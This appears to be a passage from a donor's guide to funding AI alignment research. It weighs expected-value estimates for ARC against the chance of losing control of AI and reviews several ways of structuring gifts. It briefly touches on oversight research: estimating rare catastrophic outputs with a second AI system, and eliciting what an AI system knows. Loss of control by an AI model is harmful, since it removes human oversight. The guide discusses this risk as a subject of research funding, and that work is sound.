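A small grant can mislead donors, because funders sometimes give less for reasons unrelated to an applicant's quality. Mowshowitz gave direct support for alignment research a low priority in SFF's 2024 round, partly because he thought other funders could easily see its value. He also gave one policy organisation less than he later wished he had, because of how he had allowed for matching funds.

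Funders are often polite when they refuse an organisation and may give no reason. Several refusals can also reflect one person's opinion, just as favourable reports from friends overlap. If three funders refused after consulting the same adviser, their refusals count as one piece of evidence.

### What is a 1% chance worth?

An organisation can pass every check so far and still have almost no chance of affecting AI, so a donor needs some estimate of that chance to decide how much to give. Mike Winer of ARC put it at 1% when speaking to visiting mathematicians, and put the chance of people losing control of powerful AI at 50%. Antena 3 and newmoney's *AI*, which both retell the *New York Times* article about him, also report a 22% chance that most people die as a result of losing control.

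The two accounts leave some doubt about whether 22% is the overall chance of mass death. In the newmoney version, the 22% seems to apply only if people lose control, which would make the overall chance 11%. The calculation here uses 22%, so every result would be half as large if 11% is correct.

Suppose a donor is considering a gift of $1 million, which would pay for a tenth of ARC's work and provide a tenth of its chance of success. If most people would otherwise die, about 5 billion lives are at stake. The expected number of lives saved is:

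0.22 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 5 billion = 1.1 million

That is less than a dollar per life, which would make it one of the best possible gifts, but the result depends heavily on the 1% figure.

| Chance that ARC prevents a disaster that would otherwise happen | Expected lives saved by $1 million | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,100,000 | $0.91 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11,000 | $91 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 110 | $9,091 |

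If the donor could instead save a life for $5,000 by paying for malaria nets, ARC would be the better choice whenever its chance of success was above about 1 in 550,000. Nobody can tell whether its chance is that high, because no records show how often small groups of theorists have prevented a catastrophe. Even if the world survives, it may never be clear whether ARC made the difference.

People also disagree about the danger. According to Antena 3, professional forecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction below 1%. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts it above 10% within the next decade. These figures are not directly comparable with Winer's, because extinction is a narrower outcome than the death of most people. Replacing his 22% with 1% would divide the value of the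 gift by 22, whereas that value varies by a factor of 10,000 or more across the plausible range for ARC's chance of success.

The value of ARC's research could be negative. ARC might draw talented people away from more useful work, or discover something that helps companies build dangerous AI sooner. A table that starts with a positive chance of success leaves out these possible harms.

Critics also object more generally that calculations of this kind can justify almost anything. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises to save a trillion lives by magic in return. If there is a one in a billion chance that he is telling the truth, handing over the wallet saves 1,000 lives on average. If the victim thinks the chance is smaller, the stranger can promise to save more lives. Donors who accept this reasoning will give their money to whoever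 makes the largest claim.

Defenders reply that 1% is far more than one in a billion. People insure their houses against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening, and few would call it irrational to spend a modest sum on a 1% chance of ending a deadly epidemic. ARC is also one of many groups working on AI safety. Each may have a small chance of making the difference while the groups together have a large one, just as a single vote rarely decides an election.

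The reply answers anyone who thinks a 1% chance is too small to act on. It doesn't answer the doubt that the 1% is only a guess, because the mugger could claim a 1% chance too. Unlike the mugger, ARC can show proofs, working code and criticism from outsiders. That evidence makes a chance of one in a billion hard to believe, but a donor can't use it to tell 1% from 0.01%.

To limit the damage from a bad guess, donors can use untestable estimates only to choose among organisations that have passed the other checks. They can also decide in advance what share of their giving may depend on such estimates. A donor who spends a tenth of their budget this way loses at most that tenth if the whole idea is mistaken.

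### Choose the form of the gift

The best form depends on how much the donor has managed to find out and on what the researchers need.

| Form | When it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct gift | The donor knows the work well | Nothing prompts the donor to look again |
| Gift to a fund | The donor has little time | The fund may not support theory |
| Staged grant | A new group wants a large sum | Researchers may choose problems that suit the milestones |
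| Prize | The question is precise and the answer is easy to check | Entrants need another income |
| Payment for past results | The value of the work is already clear | It comes too late for people who can't afford to start |

Direct gifts suit donors with what Mowshowitz calls local knowledge. He argues in the thezvi guide that such a gift is more likely to pay for something that would not otherwise happen, and that it shows other donors that someone who knows the researcher is willing to pay. Local knowledge also addresses his worry about adverse selection, because the donor knows why nobody else has paid. Donors may mistake liking a person for understanding their research, but asking one stranger to read a paper is an easy way to guard against that.

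Donors can save time by giving through a fund, but it helps to check the fund's recent grants first. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five grants, worth about $1.16 million in total. They paid for tests of AI models, a public dashboard of test results, efforts to protect the UK's safety institutions, and coordination among about 130 organisations. These may well have been good choices, but none of the grants went to theoretical alignment research, which would have disappointed anyone who gave to the fund hoping to support it.

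Staged grants are useful when most new groups will fail. Suppose ten groups each want $20 million and only one is sound. Funding them all costs $200 million. The donor could instead give each group $2 million first, then a further $20 million to those approved by a referee who is right 80% of the time. On average the referee approves 2.6 groups, which brings the total to $72 million. The referee has a 20% chance of rejecting the sound group, but the average cost per sound group funded still falls from $200 million to $90 million.

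Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind is a programme for founders of AI safety organisations. According to Astral Codex Ten, it provides up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation.

If a grant for theoretical work requires four papers a year, researchers will pick problems they already know how to solve. A better milestone is a decision, such as whether a proposed definition gives sensible answers in ten test cases that an outsider chose. Funding conditions can also measure the wrong thing. Resolution's conditional $52 million, for instance, depends on its growth, not the quality of its research.

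ARC has tried two kinds of competition. In 2022 it offered prizes for ideas about how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, and its own researchers judged the proposals. The questions in its recent contest with AIcrowd have measurable answers, so an entrant can win without sharing ARC's opinions. The second kind gives a donor better evidence, but it can't be used for much of agent foundations, where the questions have no measurable answers. Prizes also pay most entrants nothing. If a researcher has a 5% chance of winning $100,000, the expected reward is $5,000, which is not enough to live on for six months.

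Paying for past results lets the donor judge finished work rather than a proposal. In the thezvi guide, Mowshowitz wants such rewards to become normal for people who make big contributions. He also thinks donors should trust these people's choice of next project more than a new applicant's. Researchers who expected to be rewarded later could take on risky problems without first persuading a committee. But it may take ten years to recognise a good definition, and by then its author may have left for a better-paid job.

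### The procedure applied to ARC

ARC makes a good test case because it publishes its aims and has had both internal and external critics.

A donor can check whether an organisation's research has a clear path to use. ARC's path is unusually clear, but ARC has not yet completed the first step, which is to extend its methods from random networks to trained ones. Before developers can use its estimates of rare disasters, the methods must also extend to very large models, a second AI system must recognise catastrophic outputs correctly, and companies must be willing to use the result.

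For a donor who examines one paper, the obvious choice is ARC's 2026 paper on random networks, since everything else depends on it. Outsiders can check it using the public code and the contest, and Parulekar and Liu have already improved on ARC's earlier experiments. This is good evidence that ARC does real research.

A donor should also ask who checks any mathematics that AI systems write for the staff. Antena 3 describes Winer asking ChatGPT to state one of his conjectures precisely and then prove it. ChatGPT returned several pages of unfinished arguments, and when he told it to try harder, it worked for more than two hours.

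A donor can compare an organisation's past plans with its results. Within about a year, ARC met its goal of beating sampling on random networks, but it still hasn't precisely defined its older aim of detecting good answers given for the wrong reasons. One ARC researcher said that continued failure on simple examples would be a red flag. A donor could write to him in a year and ask whether he sees one.

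ARC returned its FTX grant when it might have kept it, which is a good sign of its honesty. Its tax returns are less useful than usual, because those for its first years also cover the testing team that became METR, and the growth planned for 2026 won't appear in a return until well into 2027. The thezvi guide estimated in 2025 that ARC could use between $250,000 and $2 million, but that was before Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC and planned to expand it, so a donor needs an up-to-date ARC budget.

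ARC publishes no list of funders that turned it down. The closest substitute is David Matolcsi's account of why he lost confidence in its research after working there, which donors should read before giving a large sum. Approval from some big funders would be weak evidence of ARC's quality because Christiano has ties to them. He once advised Open Philanthropy, and 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) mentions that he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. A grant from that foundation would be little evidence of quality unless he had stayed out of the decision.

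Donors who find ARC's path plausible could reasonably pay for a year of general research and renew the grant if ARC makes its method work on a trained network, even a tiny one. Those who like the mathematics but doubt the path could offer a prize, open to anyone, for the same result. A donor who shares Matolcsi's doubts might pay him, or another critic who knows the work, to test whether the method can ever explain a rare disaster.
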